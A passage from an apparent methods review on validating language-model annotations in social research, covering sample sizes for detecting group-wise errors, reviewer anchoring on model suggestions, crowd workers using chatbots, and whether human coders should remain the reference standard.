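The researcher should start by listing the comparisons the study will make, because the human check has to cover the groups being compared. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what level of agreement the study needs, and to stratify the human-labelled sample by any groups they plan to compare, which means drawing a separate random sample from each group.

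The samples from each group of writers should usually be about the same size. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) instead recommends a sample that is representative of the whole dataset and large enough to estimate overall accuracy to within 1 percentage point. For a model that is 96 per cent accurate, this takes about 1,475 texts, but a group that wrote 5 per cent of the dataset would contribute only about 74 of them.

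A standard formula gives the sample size needed to compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

texts per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level if the rates really differ by the assumed amount. For false positive rates of 5 and 12 per cent, the researcher needs about 245 texts per group that lack the feature, since only those can produce false positives. If 20 per cent of texts have the feature, the total rises to roughly 306 texts per group.

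Differences in detection rates are harder to find, because only texts that have the feature provide any information about them:

| Difference between the groups | Texts per group if 20% have the feature | Texts per group if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates of 5% and 12% | 306 | 250 |
| Detection rates of 90% and 80% | 980 | 9,800 |

Labelling 9,800 texts per group by hand to validate a model is impractical, but the researcher can reduce the work by sampling separately from the texts the model labelled yes and those it labelled no. In the two-group example, 18 per cent of the model's positive labels are wrong in group A and 35 per cent in group B. Checking about 107 positive labels per group would be enough to detect this difference.

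The share of positive labels that are wrong also depends on how common the feature is, so a difference in that share does not prove that the false positive rates differ. To estimate those rates, the researcher also needs to check some of the texts that the model labelled negative, and to weight each checked text by the number of texts it represents. Suppose the researcher checks 110 of group A's 1,100 positive labels and 195 of its 3,900 negative ones. Each checked positive then represents 10 texts and each checked negative 20. The estimated false positive rate would be about 5 per cent with these weights, which is correct, and about 9.5 per cent without them.

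Missed cases are hard to find because they are scattered among the many texts that the model labelled "no". A keyword list or a second model can pick out the texts most likely to be missed cases, as long as the researcher also samples from the rest. Including many speakers also helps. Ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, because the model may make the same mistake on all of that person's answers.

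Pangakis and colleagues suggest labelling between 250 and 1,250 randomly chosen texts, and many more if fewer than 1 per cent have the feature. Labelling 250 may be enough to measure overall performance, but the comparison of false positive rates between the two groups needs about 612 texts in total.

### Labelling the sample and comparing the errors

The human coders should not see the model's labels, which could influence their own. If the sample includes extra texts that the model labelled yes, the researcher should shuffle them with the rest so that the coders cannot guess the model's label. Pangakis and colleagues recommend that at least two experts label the texts, using the same codebook as the model.

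The researcher should not use these texts to improve the prompt. Fang and colleagues recommend exploring possible prompts, selecting one, and then evaluating it on human-labelled texts not used in the first two stages. Otherwise the best prompt's score will partly reflect luck on those particular texts. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 85 per cent and made independent errors, the best score on 100 texts would average about 90 per cent. Real prompts tend to make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

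After collecting both sets of labels, the researcher calculates the false positive rate and the detection rate for each group, with confidence intervals. The researcher then regresses the label errors on the variables in the study, as in the work on Rohingya interviews. This regression should include every explanatory variable from the downstream analysis. For example, errors related to parents' education can distort the estimated difference between refugees and hosts if the downstream regression also includes education.

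In the two-group example, this regression would estimate the false gap itself, which is 5.6 percentage points. Detecting it with 80 per cent power takes about 425 texts per group, more than the 306 needed for false positives alone, because the missed cases add noise.

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. With 50 texts per group, the estimate of the false gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the check could not rule out a bias large enough to explain many published findings. About 510 texts per group would reduce the margin to 3 points if the model had group A's error rates in both groups. A researcher whose main finding is a gap of 15 points could then be fairly confident that labelling errors did not create it.

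Checking many groups and categories makes false alarms more likely. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's error rates across demographic groups of annotators, rather than speakers. In one dataset, the model disagreed with 38 per cent of the labels from Black annotators and with 23 to 30 per cent of those from other ethnic groups. The study ran 21 tests and therefore lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.002. With that threshold, detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5 and 12 per cent would take about 470 texts per group that lack the feature, instead of 245. A researcher can avoid needing some of these extra texts by choosing the most important comparisons in advance.

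### Errors that people and models share

Comparing a model with human coders reveals only the errors on which they disagree. If the coders and the model both read double negatives as a sign of anger, their labels will match, and the check will count the wrong labels as correct. A larger sample does not fix this. The replacement test in *AltRA-Test* has the same weakness, because a model that shares the annotators' prejudice will agree with them more often and is therefore more likely to pass.

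Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest having two additional people label a small sample using the model's instructions. These people must not have helped to create the reference labels. If they make the same kinds of error as the model, the method attributes part of the model's error to ambiguity in the task:

error due to the task = model's error rate × human error rate / (human error rate + model's error rate)

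The method applies this separately to one-step errors on a rating scale and to larger errors. If the model was one step off on 20 per cent of texts and the new coders on 10 per cent, the method would attribute a third of the model's one-step errors, or 6.7 percentage points, to the task.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four educational tasks. It can help a researcher decide whether to rewrite the codebook or look for a better model. But the formula uses only how often people and the model are wrong, not whether they are wrong about the same texts. It also treats errors common to both as caused by the task, so it would classify a shared prejudice as ambiguity.

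### Swapping the cue and keeping the text

Experiments that change only a name or the dialect in a text avoid this problem because they do not need human labels. If the codebook makes the speaker's identity irrelevant, a consistent difference between the labels for the two versions is an error, even if every human coder would have made it too.

The approach comes from software testing. According to *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), Ribeiro and colleagues brought it to language technology with CheckList, a method that replaces names, places or other details in a template to expose a model's failures. Fairness researchers then applied it to demographic descriptions.

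Swaps also need fewer texts than a comparison of two groups, because each text serves as its own control. Suppose replacing one name with another changes 7 per cent of the labels from no to yes and none from yes to no. About 110 texts would be enough to detect this with 80 per cent power. If labels changed in both directions, the researcher would need more texts, but running the model on a few hundred extra costs very little.

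Törnberg analysed the dialect experiment this way, averaging the model's answers for each text and then comparing the two versions. Törnberg argues that the usual comparison with human labels on a small sample is unlikely to reveal such effects, and adds that models' justifications for their labels rarely mention them. Reading those justifications therefore cannot replace a swap.

The test works best on texts from the project itself. A researcher can replace names automatically, though other details, such as a home town or a religious festival, may still reveal the speaker's background. Rewriting a text in another dialect is harder and requires someone who speaks that dialect well. If a language model does the rewriting, it may exaggerate the dialect or change the meaning, so people should check that the two versions mean the same thing.

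A swap also tests only the cue that the researcher thought to change. It would not have shown whether the translation of the Rohingya interviews lost the meaning of some answers, because both versions would have contained the same translation. Nor does swapping a name reveal that a model misunderstands an idiom, since the idiom is the same in both versions. Swaps therefore complement the group-wise comparison with human labels, which can detect such misreadings if the coders know the community well.

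Giving both versions to human coders would show whether the coders share the bias. Each coder should see only one version of a text, chosen at random, as in the Austrian experiment with party names. If the coders' labels also differ between versions, the researcher has a reason to remove names from the texts before anyone labels them.

### What researchers do in practice

Much of the methodological literature does little to encourage such checks. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers for *Large Language Model Hacking*. Of these, 85 recommended using language models for annotation, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. The papers that did cover it mostly relied on simple performance measures.

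The best evidence on current practice comes from Desai and colleagues' survey of eight leading journals. The 27 papers they found contained 50 measurement tasks, of which 47 were annotation and three were simulations of survey respondents. The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which supplied data for a paper's main study. They may have done checks that they did not report, but readers could not tell.

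Researchers sometimes validated only some of a model's labels. Sultan and colleagues, for example, had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

For 39 tasks, researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept, but the comparison was not always informative. In five papers, researchers did not report how well the human coders agreed with one another. For eight tasks, the other measure was an off-the-shelf program, such as one that counts emotional words. For six of these, nobody had tested the program on the task, so agreement between it and the untested model would be weak evidence that either was right.

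The survey covers only 27 papers. All appeared in prestigious journals, so it may not represent the wider literature, where reviewers may be less demanding. Desai and colleagues found no qualifying papers in the three sociology journals they searched.

### Beyond agreement with human labels

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Agreement with human labels is one form of evidence for it, called convergent validity. Desai and colleagues describe five others, using the example of a model that labels survey answers for whether people feel safe in their neighbourhood:

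| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | See whether the share of people who feel unsafe is believable |
| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure? | Compare them with the researchers' own labels |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit established theory? | See whether people feel safer where neighbours trust one another |
| Predictive | Do the labels relate to outside facts as expected? | Compare them with the presence of working street lamps |
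| Discriminant | Do they capture some other concept instead? | Test answers that criticise the neighbourhood but do not mention safety |
| Content | Do they cover the whole concept? | See whether they include traffic dangers as well as crime, if the definition does |

Researchers rarely used more than one. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had a single kind of evidence, usually convergent.

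Discriminant and content checks are especially useful for finding the cause of an error. For example, testing a model on a few answers about litter and noise will show whether it labels any complaint about a neighbourhood as fear. These checks depend on a clear definition of the concept, which was often missing. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and only four tasks had a detailed definition that specified what to include and exclude.

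Hypothesis and predictive checks can be misleading when a model is biased. Suppose a model labels people from poor districts as afraid because their answers mention the district's name. If poor districts have fewer working street lamps, the labels will correlate with street lighting as the researcher expected, even if they do not reflect how people feel. Repeating the check with district names removed from the answers would show whether the correlation depends on them.

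### Reporting standards

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent guidance on what to report. Its checklist, GUIDE-LLM, has 14 items, including the exact model version, the full prompt, any filtering of the output and any human validation. A panel of experts rated 29 candidate items, and the organisers merged and revised these into 22. In the final vote, an item needed the support of more than two-thirds of 80 experts.

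The item on human validation passed with 85 per cent. An item on whether bias or other systematic differences in the model's behaviour could affect the study's conclusions received 60 per cent and failed, so it is optional. Several experts explained informally that they had favoured items that apply to almost every study. This preference makes sense for a checklist that also covers chatbots and computer-generated survey questions, but a study that compares groups using a model's labels always needs to consider differential error.

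The checklist also sets no required method or minimum threshold for validation. Feuerriegel and colleagues ask researchers only to explain whether validation was appropriate, how they did it and what its limits were. A researcher could complete every required item after checking 50 texts and reporting one accuracy figure. Some researchers already use the checklist. For example, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes it.

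Basic reporting is still incomplete. Of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined, 26 named the model, though often only by a product name such as "ChatGPT", and 22 gave the prompt. Only 11 reported the settings that control randomness, and 10 explained what they did when the model refused or gave an unusable answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends publishing all the materials together, so that other teams can repeat the procedure with a different model family or a later version. For an annotation study, those materials should include the human labels and the group each text came from, where privacy allows, because others need them to test whether the errors differed between groups.

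## What happens when reviewers see the model's answer first

A person can check a model's labels in two ways. In independent labelling, the coder reads the text and chooses a label without seeing the model's choice. In review, the coder sees the text and the model's label together, then approves or changes the label. Papers may call both methods human validation, but only independent labelling gives the researcher a separate judgement to compare with the model's. Reviewers are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

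### An experiment with vaccine conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of model suggestions in a preregistered experiment. They hired 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main texts were 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with a codebook of 20 labels for things like a speaker's motives and unmet needs. A second set of 200 quotes came from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities, with 41 labels.

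Five workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The table shows the results for the New York quotes.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
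|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average seconds per annotation | 54 | 66–79 |

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against the independent labels, and a researcher who saw that result might well have rejected the model. The same output scored 0.79 against the reviewed labels. The score for one label, about trust in community organisations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Llama 3.1's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers reviewed its suggestions instead. The F1 scores and the count of 19 come from the plain-text version.

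The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about vaccination. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives in the independent labels but tied for second in the reviewed labels.

Reviewers took longer with suggestions, although saving time is a common reason for using them. The difference may be because they also had to rate how helpful each set of suggestions was. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Their failure rate on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly, so these checks would not have revealed the problem.

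Schroeder and colleagues chose an ambiguous task, and anchoring may be weaker when the right label is obvious. The conversation data also lacked speakers' demographics, so the experiment could not show whether the adopted labels favoured one group of speakers over another.

### How review can hide a bias

Reviewers would do little harm if they adopted only correct suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 2,784 crowd workers and a task that had right answers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that were presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them.

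Reviewers caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the coding rules to spot. Wrong labels in social research are usually of this last kind, because they look plausible and only the codebook rules them out.

Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from the difficulty of the rules. On one table where the suggestion was right but seemed to break the rules, only 21 per cent of workers handled it correctly. Workers who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptical workers did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have made workers more careful.

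Suppose a researcher uses such reviewers to validate the model's labels in the earlier two-group example, where the model's false positive rate is 5 per cent in group A and 12 per cent in group B. The reviewers check 1,000 texts from each group, leaving correct labels alone but fixing only a quarter of the wrong ones.

In group A, the model has wrongly applied the label to 40 of the 800 texts that lack the feature. Reviewers correct 10 of these mistakes and approve 30. In group B, they correct 24 of 96 and approve 72. The approved mistakes become part of the human reference labels, so the researcher counts them as model successes. Independent coders who made no mistakes would have given very different results:

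| | Independent coders | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's measured accuracy | 91% | 98% |
| Model's measured F1 score | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Measured false positive rate, group A | 5% | 1.3% |
| Measured false positive rate, group B | 12% | 3.2% |
| Gap between the groups in the human labels | 0 points | 4.2 points |

The model appears excellent, and the measured difference between its false positive rates shrinks from 7 points to about 2. A regression of the label errors on group would estimate the false gap at 1.4 points, when it is actually 5.6. If the researcher analysed the reviewed labels instead, three-quarters of the false gap would remain.

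Agreement between reviewers doesn't protect against this bias either. Two people who see the same suggestion tend to make the same mistake, so their Krippendorff's alpha rises along with the model's score. Schroeder and colleagues argue that high agreement is reassuring here only if the researcher already has reason to believe that the model's labels are better than people's.

### Might the suggestions be improvements?

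Some of the 15 extra cases of "basing decisions on data" may be correct. Schroeder's workers had to consider 20 labels for every quote, and their agreement in a pilot was low to moderate. They could easily have overlooked a passing remark about vaccine research that GPT-4 detected.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) found many such omissions in a large collection of short texts at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Language experts had labelled what each text implied about its speaker, such as age or diet. Experts then relabelled a subset using clearer guidelines. Measured against the new labels, the original labels were very precise, but their recall was often only about 0.5. In several cases, a model had found examples that people had missed. Recall was low partly because the team oversampled texts on which the model and the original labels disagreed. Some labels also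 changed because the guidelines did.

A rise in agreement doesn't show whether the suggestions helped, because agreement would rise whether reviewers adopted good labels or bad ones. A better test would be to randomly assign texts to independent or assisted coders, then have experts judge the labels that differed without knowing which coders produced them. Researchers could also plant some wrong suggestions, as Beck and colleagues did. If reviewers adopted those about as often as the right ones, they were mostly deferring to the model. Researchers should report the results of both tests separately for each group of speakers, because suggestions might improve the labels for one group and worsen them for another.

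*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) shows that blind judging is practical. Three trained people and five models independently applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. An education expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert had a preference in 515 human–model pairs and chose the human set in 51.5 per cent of them. Results varied by code. When only one set in a pair included a code for tiered support to pupils, the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the human uses and 27 per cent of the model uses. For a code about inquiry and deep questions, the figures were 23 and 65 per cent.

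Other experts might have chosen differently, and the result does not settle whether human labels should take priority at all. But it suggests that a reviewer who adopted every suggestion would have improved some codes and made others worse. Liu and colleagues' coders did not see suggestions, so we can't tell from the study which ones real reviewers would have adopted.

Schroeder's data allow an easier, partial test, because some workers saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw Llama's. If suggestions help people notice what is in a quote, the two groups should produce similar labels. If people mostly defer to the model, the groups should differ wherever the models do. The team released the annotations, so other researchers could make this comparison. But agreement between the groups would not be conclusive, because both models might have made the same mistake.

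### Delays, explanations and confidence scores

One precaution is to show the model's suggestion only after the coder has chosen a label. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 crowd workers to classify news excerpts as left, centre or right. The workers then saw GPT's label with a brief or detailed explanation and could change their answer. Their agreement with GPT rose from 63.4 to 68.3 per cent with brief explanations and from 59.1 to 75.3 per cent with detailed ones. These increases are much smaller than those in the vaccine experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

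GPT's labels matched the reference labels, which reflected each publisher's political leaning, only about half the time. Workers became more confident whether or not the label matched. Detailed explanations roughly tripled the odds that a worker would switch answers, so they may make a wrong label more persuasive. Showing the model's label only after workers have answered helps mainly because it preserves their first answers. Researchers can then use the first answers to validate the model and the revised ones to look for omissions. Gao and colleagues also showed model output only after annotators had made their own judgements.

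Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence might reduce anchoring. Related research offers little support for this, though most of it studied tasks other than annotation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a finding that hedged answers made people less likely to accept the AI's answer but no more accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate than when they saw the AI's answer alone.

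Some models' confidence scores are also more informative than others'. In Liu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8's codes matched human ones 17 per cent of the time when its stated confidence was lowest and 83 per cent when it was 0.9 or higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with people hardly changed as its stated confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A well-calibrated score may be more useful for choosing which texts need human labels than for guiding the coders who label them. Coders should still work without seeing the model's suggestions, and the researcher should also check some high-confidence labels, because a biased model can report high confidence in wrong answers.

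Experts may resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the evidence is thin. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, but they cite work by Choi and colleagues in which analysts who saw a model's list of topics produced different lists from those who did not. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 text fragments. When they labelled without seeing the model's choices, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 per cent longer, so the team kept the faster method. With two people and so few texts, the test could easily have missed a serious bias.

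### Crowd workers who use language models themselves

Even when a researcher hides the model's labels, crowd workers can give model-influenced answers if they consult a chatbot. If a model is 85 per cent accurate and a third of the reference labels secretly come from that same model, its measured accuracy will be 90 per cent. A different chatbot would usually inflate the score less, though not negligibly. In the vaccine experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the independent workers.

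Estimates of how often crowd workers use language models vary widely. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used them on a text-summarising task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025. They found signs of model use in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific, another recruitment platform, and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Both studies asked for written answers, which are easy to get from a chatbot, and neither could confirm who had used one.

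The best current evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all regular ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

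The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots whose histories the team did not collect. The rate across Prolific could be lower, because many workers there use ChatGPT less often. The figure does not apply to Mechanical Turk.

An average of 1 per cent would barely affect a validation study with many workers. But if a researcher hires only three coders and one of them relies on a chatbot throughout, a third of the labels are contaminated.

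Model use is particularly difficult to detect in annotation. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed model use, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. A worker who ticks a category leaves no writing to examine. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not screen. Researchers paid for nearly all the assisted work, including all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and whose instructions had clearly banned AI.

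Records of what workers do in the browser are more promising. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting is a relatively reliable sign of model use, and they recommend recording keystrokes as well. In an annotation task, such records would show a worker copying the text out of the page, but not one photographing the screen. Blocking copy and paste reduced model use on Mechanical Turk, but the quality of the data fell. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting and added bot checks before 165 crowd workers labelled political science texts. These workers agreed with the human reference labels consistently less than language models did, which suggests that few of them were copying a good model's answers.

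Software agents that complete whole tasks without a person need different checks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents and 17 per cent of AI agents passed a video-based attention check. This check would not catch a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for the labels.

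## Whether human labels should be the standard

Coders who never see the model's labels or consult a chatbot produce labels that are independent of the model's, but they can still be wrong, and their mistakes distort the model's measured accuracy. If the coders answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 per cent of texts, a perfect model will seem to be 90 per cent accurate. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the coders', will match them on only 86 per cent of texts. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but makes exactly the coders' mistakes will match them on every text.

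Some political scientists now argue that human labels should lose their special status.

### Fourteen tasks without an answer key

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean (2026) compared people and models without assuming that either was right. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added a study of climate change as a security issue, a concept that even specialists find hard. From each study they chose one yes-or-no category, such as negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled every text without discussing the hard cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

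The coders agreed much more on some tasks than on others, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table groups the tasks by how well the coders agreed.

| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
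| Alpha between the coders and each model except Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did worse than the rest. The others agreed with the coders roughly as well as the coders agreed with one another, although the weakest of these fell well short of that level on the more reliable tasks.

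People and models also had trouble with the same texts. With three coders and a yes-or-no label, every disputed text still has a majority label, and the last row of the table shows how often the models chose it. Two models picked at random would disagree roughly 8 per cent of the time when the coders were unanimous and 25 per cent when they were split.

Even experts often disagreed on the texts that divided the models. Five specialists labelled texts from two of the tasks, climate security and World Bank loan conditions. They agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60 per cent on those where the models agreed least.

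Nakamura and colleagues blame ambiguity in the texts and the codebooks. Readers can also disagree about a text that has a right answer, so disagreement alone doesn't show ambiguity, but a further test supports their explanation. They rewrote the codebook for a task about whether American advisers in Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions poorly. The coders were relabelling texts they had already read, using rules their own team had written, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement, but it can't explain the improvement in the models.

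The researchers see little reason to prefer attentive human coders over models on quality alone. They conclude that when the two disagree, nobody should presume the human is right.

### Models that may be better than the coders

Testing whether a model is better than people requires a task whose correct answers do not depend on anyone's interpretation. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, used one such task, identifying politicians' parties from their tweets. Party labels can be checked against public records, which is not possible for a judgment such as whether a speech is emotive. Pangakis and Wolken doubt that results like this generalise, because most such studies cover only a few tasks.

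Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, recommend checking a cheaper model against a gold-standard sample. Because models have improved, they would let either people or a leading model produce that sample. Their 2026 working paper on the subject is titled *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*.

Bisbee and Spirling also think that wrong labels will rarely overturn a study's conclusions. They studied yes-or-no labels used as an explanatory variable in a regression, where errors generally shrank the estimate by a moderate amount. But in one of their own examples, three versions of GPT mislabelled 20 to 23 per cent of social media posts for offensiveness, and were wrong more than twice as often about offensive posts as about inoffensive ones. They warn that their correction can fail or inflate the estimate in such cases. Baumann and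 colleagues, who tested differences between groups of real texts, found that wrong labels led to wrong conclusions much more often.

Reference labels from a leading model are cheap, but relying on them can hide errors that models share. All 19 models in Törnberg's dialect experiment rated African American English as less professional, so checking one against another would have revealed little of the bias.

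Hansen (2026) proposes a way to validate labels when no reliable benchmark exists. A model tries to reconstruct a passage from its labels, and the labels pass if the reconstruction keeps the original meaning. On news articles, the method identified economic meanings that human evaluators had missed. Labels that reflect a prejudice could still pass if the model reconstructing the passage shares it.

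Whether models outperform human annotators also depends on which annotators they are compared with. In the study of refugee needs, two experts with a clear codebook and plenty of time produced the reference labels, and the best models matched 87 to 93 per cent of them. Marston and colleagues suggest that this may be more consistent than the routine coding many humanitarian organisations can manage.

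### How good the human coders were

Nakamura's team used only three coders, who had no training on the tasks. Research teams usually train coders on practice texts and have them discuss their disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately skipped this step because the models could not have taken part in the discussions, and they accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also reconstructed the codebooks from descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5.

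They partly answered this objection with three further studies that had detailed codebooks. For two of these, they could compare the doctoral students' agreement with that of the original coders. The students' alpha was 0.51 against the original coders' 0.45 on one study and 0.55 against 0.56 on the other, so the students were not unusually poor coders. On the third, about political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the original labels better than the students did, with alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 against 0.46. The dataset dates from 2015, so some of its labels may have been in the models' training data.

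Discussion between coders can change whether a model passes validation. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to pushy users, three people and six models coded conversation transcripts. The test left out one person at a time and checked whether a model agreed with the remaining people better than that person did. Four of the six models passed. After the people settled their disagreements, their agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.79, and no single model passed against the new labels.

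Higher agreement after a discussion does not prove that the labels are better, since a confident coder may have persuaded the others. But because discussion can raise agreement, "as good as human coders" is a weak claim unless the researcher also reports how much work the humans did.

Average agreement does not show whose texts were mislabeled. This limitation matters more for research comparing groups, and more training would not fix it. Nakamura and colleagues did not test whether errors varied between groups of speakers, so their results are compatible with the kind of bias that Ashwin and colleagues found in the Rohingya interviews.

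Agreement between people and models also cannot reveal a prejudice they share. The Austrian coders and the models, for example, both reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party. Liu and colleagues advise against treating high agreement among human coders as proof that they are right. In their study, coders sometimes shared an overly cautious reading of a code, and the expert, judging blind, preferred the models' labels.

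### How coders' backgrounds affect their labels

Human labels depend on who the coder is, especially when the category is hate speech or racism. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed about 136,000 labels that 8,472 crowd workers had given to social media posts. They paired each worker characteristic with each characteristic of the people the posts attacked. For example, they compared men's labels on posts about gay people with other workers' labels on the same posts. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings, at a fairly lenient threshold of 10 per cent after correction for the number of tests.

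To measure the direction of a difference, they used

intensity = (more severe − less severe) / (more severe + less severe)

"More severe" is the number of comparisons in which the group's label was harsher than the other workers' label, and "less severe" is the number in which it was milder. Intensity was 0.74 for men labelling posts about gay people, so when men and other workers disagreed, the men's label was harsher about 87 per cent of the time.

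Most of the differences were mild. Workers were slightly more likely than people outside their group to label posts about that group as hateful, though for some groups the opposite was true. Older people labelled more posts as hateful than younger people did. People with a PhD labelled fewer posts as hateful than most others did, which is a concern for fields where academics supply the reference labels. Giorgi and colleagues compared the groups only with one another, so their results can't establish which group was right.

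In a dataset this large, a difference can be statistically significant without being important. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied tweets that had each been labelled for sexism by six people. The annotators' demographics explained about 8 per cent of the variation in labels, and the tweets' content explained much more. Similarly, in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), people's disagreement about a text was a much better predictor than their demographics of whether a model would agree with them.

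Even small differences in how coders label texts can bias a comparison between groups if different coders label each group's texts. Assigning texts to coders at random prevents this, but it does not help if all the coders share a bias about one of the groups.

Annotators' experience may affect their labels more than broad demographic categories do. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kathirgamalingam, Lind and colleagues surveyed crowd workers about marginalisation and had them label racism in German news texts. Workers affected by marginalisation, or aware of it, labelled the texts systematically differently from the others. *Paying Attention to Marginalised Groups in Human and Computational Content Coding* (Bruns, 2024), which describes a talk on the project, reports that GPT-4o was closer to the human labels than GPT-3.5 on average. However, GPT-4o diverged systematically from the human labels in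 reports about crime and marginalised people and in passages with figures on migration. A study of racism in the news would depend heavily on such texts.

Asking a model to play different kinds of coders has not been a good substitute for hiring those coders. Giorgi and colleagues had Solar, a small open model, relabel the dataset while impersonating each of the original workers. Its labels differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings. In the 36 pairings where both the people and the model showed a difference, the intensities were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). Mohammadi and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o and Llama models personas often failed to bring their labels closer to people's, and sometimes made the labels worse. Newer models might be better at this, but a researcher would need labels from the real groups to find out.

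### Deciding whose judgement counts

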